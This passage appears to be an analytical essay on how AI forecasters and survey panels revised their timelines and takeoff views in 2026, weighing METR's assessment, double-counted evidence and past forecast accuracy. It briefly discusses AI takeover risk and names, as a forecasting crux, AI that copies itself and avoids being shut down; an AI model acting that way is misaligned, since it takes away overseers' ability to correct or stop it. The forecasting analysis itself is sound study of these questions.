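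She suggests a question to show this. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old pace, would those fields then make each year? One person might answer two and another a hundred, even if they agree about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

The table sorts six people by what they changed.

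| Person | Earlier position | Later position | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2022: 30% chance of a hard takeoff, 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | November 2026: one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow | Timelines, and probably takeoff by inference |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | November 2026: by 2030, possibly in 2027 | Timelines and takeoff |
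| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026: even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | November 2026: probably in 2027 | Timelines only |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008: village idiot and Einstein almost side by side | 2025: he had underestimated the distance | Conceded a prediction, kept the conclusion |
| Sam Altman | January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Summer 2025: AGI is "not a super-useful term" | Reinterpretation |
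| David Sacks | August 2025: close competition contradicts rapid takeoff | September 2026: fear of AI is "becoming a panic" | Reinterpretation |

### Christiano's forecast and his own test

Christiano is the most important case, because he had been the chief defender of gradual takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

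In 2022 he forecast a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which is about 1.6% a year if spread evenly. He now thinks a more demanding milestone has about twenty times that chance of being reached in the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Christiano's reason was that AI companies are automating their own research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it.

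We have to infer from his figures whether this amounts to accepting sudden takeoff by Christiano's 2018 test, under which takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If output grows 3% a year until superintelligence arrives in November 2027, it will then be about 13% higher than four years earlier. If it starts doubling every year from that point, takeoff will have been sudden.

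Takeoff could still count as gradual under this test, because superintelligence might need time to build factories and power stations before output can double in a year. If growth rose from 3% to 50% in November 2027 and stayed there, output would complete a four-year doubling by about the middle of 2029. Takeoff would count as gradual if the first one-year doubling began after that. But this outcome would not fit the idea behind the test, since Christiano had expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built a vastly superhuman system, and here the transformation comes afterwards.

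His overall estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff has probably risen, even though the one-in-three chance he gives to superintelligence within a year is close to the roughly 30% he had always given to a sudden takeoff. If superintelligence within a year would nearly always mean a sudden takeoff, his total could stay near 30% only if he thought a sudden takeoff almost impossible on any longer timeline. If he still gives it 30% on longer timelines, the total is about 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.3), or 53%.

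Still, Christiano may have changed his mind about little except the date. In 2021 Kokotajlo already understood him to think that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. In the accelerating pattern Christiano sketched that year, AI output doubles three times in 21 months. Anyone who holds that model and comes to believe that the first doubling is under way should expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

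On this reading, Christiano's theory of how AI research accelerates has held up. The theory was reassuring because he also expected years of warning from the economy, and that forecast has not held up.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel's change is easier to classify because he described it himself. On 13 November he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years off, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, or plausibly in 2027.

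He also now believes that automated research will compress so much progress into a single year that expert-level AI in every field will follow soon after. This is a claim about takeoff that he says he did not believe a couple of months earlier.

His evidence was AI's record in mathematics, METR's assessment, and the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their use of AI in research. He had also spent three months arguing about the question with others. None of this evidence concerns what happens once AI has taken over research completely. For that he relies on an argument that was available before 2026, and the evidence changed how seriously he took it.

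Patel still says that current models lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their productivity, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He used to treat the missing abilities as a reason to expect a long wait, but now expects automated researchers to supply them.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less impressed by the same evidence. Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

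Erdil traced most of the difference to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no additional chips and hardly any new data beyond what AI generates. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this with any confidence.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. As progress accelerates, he expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away". He and Erdil therefore disagree about whether returns to research are high enough to make growth self-reinforcing with a fixed supply of chips. METR's public findings do not establish how high those returns are.

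In the interview, both men agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart. Moving from 20% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and moving from 10% to 50% takes 9 to 1. Those ratios are large compared with those from the evidence since 2022, but one clear measurement of the returns to research might provide evidence that strong.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be of limited use in judging who is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects those things too, so they would not be evidence for one view over the other. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will count against Kokotajlo's date, but he already allowed for 2028 or 2029.

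Jane Street, a trading firm, had invited Kokotajlo and Erdil to a panel in San Francisco that October, along with Greenblatt and the researcher Jaime Sevilla. According to a notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026), the firm planned the panel as a return to the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson that it hosted in 2011. The 2011 debate was about whether AI would lead to an intelligence explosion at all, whereas Kokotajlo and Erdil both think one is possible within three years.

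### What moved Kokotajlo's group

In 2021 Kokotajlo already expected a sudden takeoff, so he has mostly revised his dates since then. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, the group he forecasts with, moved their dates only slightly, but they made a much larger change less than three months later.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single cause of their change of position. They calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speedup that their AI 2027 scenario had placed five months later. They tried several ways of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028.

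The group's existing model gave the earliest date. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median arrival date in these was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because that implies slower growth than is usual in the model's simulations that reach 1.7.

Most of these methods start from data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The filtered model also relies on extreme cases, because the group's model had assigned the 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability beforehand, and only futures consistent with it were kept. If the mismatch came from an error in how the model represents AI research, and not just from chance, those futures are a poor guide to the following year. The group looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion.

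Tadepalli (2026) moved in the opposite direction in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings, but became less comfortable with that position as he thought about it. METR studied progress towards automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts at everything. They expect that step to be slow because somebody has to collect data in fields outside AI, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about this.

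METR's work is a reasonable basis for Kokotajlo's group to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, but their confidence that AI able to do all white-collar work will follow within months comes from their model. Tadepalli's objection applies to takeoff even more than to timelines, since that last step is much of what people mean by takeoff.

### Altman, Yudkowsky and Sacks

Altman changed his vocabulary more than his position. In 2023 he defended building AI early and releasing it step by step, partly to keep takeoff gradual. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and by that summer he no longer found the term "AGI" very useful.

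Dropping the term is reasonable, because AI can be far ahead of people at mathematics and still unable to do many ordinary jobs. But dropping it also removed the standard for checking the January claim. Altman didn't give a probability in either remark or say how quickly AI would improve after reaching AGI, so the remarks are not much evidence that he changed his view of takeoff. He also runs a company whose investors and regulators listen to what he says about AGI.

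Yudkowsky conceded that AI would take longer than he had expected to get from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He kept his conclusion because he thinks the danger comes after AI passes Einstein's level. His position is consistent, but it means that nothing AI did within the human range could have counted heavily against it. Sacks had treated close competition between companies as evidence against rapid takeoff, but the acceleration reported at Anthropic makes that argument weaker than it was in 2025.

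### One report behind many changes

Several of the changes of November 2026 share a source, METR's assessment. Patel and Kokotajlo's group both cite it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts Christiano's forecast among the reactions to it. The forecasters also influence one another. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines again when he heard Christiano's interview, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that the interview "adds further fuel to this process".

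Someone who counts each of these people as separate evidence will move much too far. Suppose METR's findings favour an early intelligence explosion by 2 to 1. Someone who starts at 20% should then move to 33%. If they also count three forecasters who moved because of the same findings as another 2 to 1 each, they will end up at 80%.

Mowshowitz thinks many people were really correcting an earlier failure to pay attention, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. He asks what they had expected METR to find. This criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably. But AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, so outside confirmation is useful even when it contains no surprises. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have overreacted, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027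 somewhat below 50%.

Public figures are a poor sample for other reasons too. Their essays and interviews overrepresent dramatic changes of mind, because people who read the same report and keep their views usually publish nothing. Public figures also choose when to speak and how to word their forecasts, so two statements by the same person often refer to different milestones. Many hold positions that may influence what they say, whether on OpenAI's board, at Google DeepMind or in government. To find out how evidence changes people's views, researchers need to choose the participants and questions beforehand, then ask the same people again later.

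### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

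For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of what followed.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. In log-odds, the gap between the two medians narrowed from 8.4 to 7.7 bits. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had moved them.

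The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, though people in the takeoff debate cite these kinds of evidence most often.

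The study was about risk, but its participants also disagreed about takeoff. Both groups thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks would probably exist by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics therefore seem to expect centuries to pass between the two developments. The institute lists the reasons for this gap among its open questions.

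Part of the explanation may be that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. A few years of AI progress does little to settle which assumption is right. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that the chain from METR to Christiano to Häggström is a normal way for views on AI to spread.

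### A panel asked twice in nine months

A larger study has since followed people through a period of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025 with their answers from April and May 2026. Participants rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9.

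The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their original answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A full point separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds substantially. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity grew from 38% to 53%.

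The panel's dates remained far later than those of the public figures. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement to come in 2050 if it does occur before 2100. Together, these medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI was demanding. The AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

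AI had almost reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts by the time the survey closed. The median expert predicted that AI's longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The panel answered before METR's work at Anthropic, so its members may have changed their views further since. But the survey suggests that a year of fast progress changes most forecasters' views only modestly, which was not apparent from the essays and interviews of November.

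### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecast accuracy is another way to judge whose changes of mind deserve attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the specialists had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

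The Olympiad result surprised both groups of forecasters most. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Christiano's 8% was therefore typical of expert forecasts. Under the scoring rule of his bet with Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's 16% scored 0.9 bits better than the specialists' forecast and 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters'.

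Participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were less accurate than a forecast that simply extended the current trend.

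One commenter on the 2023 collaboration had argued that if a long argument fails to move superforecasters, with their good records, it is probably a bad argument. The superforecasters' results on AI weaken that inference but do not reverse it, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate with their views about long-term risk.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts from the following years, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic.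 Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

Todd names two forecasting mistakes. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. Todd also did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Correcting both mistakes made the later forecasts more accurate. Extending the trend works well when people agree on which trend to extend, and since 2024 the newer, steeper one has usually been the better choice.

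Revenue also exceeded most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 forecast only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI 2027 predicted a sudden takeoff and still forecast very large revenue before it, which supports Byrnes's objection that expecting a sudden takeoff does not require expecting low revenue beforehand.

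Forecasters predicted AI's effects on the wider economy much more accurately. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. People who have shortened their timelines since 2025 have therefore had to correct their forecasts of what AI can do, but not of how fast it changes the economy. If both patterns continue, AI will reach any given level of ability sooner, with less economic change beforehand than Christiano's test requires.
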